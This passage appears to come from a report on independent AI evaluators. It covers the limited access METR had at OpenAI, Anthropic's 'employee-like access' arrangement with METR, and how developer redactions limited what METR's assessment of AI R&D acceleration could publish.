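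METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. In November, OpenAI made agreements with outside assessors to embed them in the company.

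In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, so it wants outsiders to examine that material and publish their conclusions. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

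The first results showed how much a developer's right to redact can limit what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.
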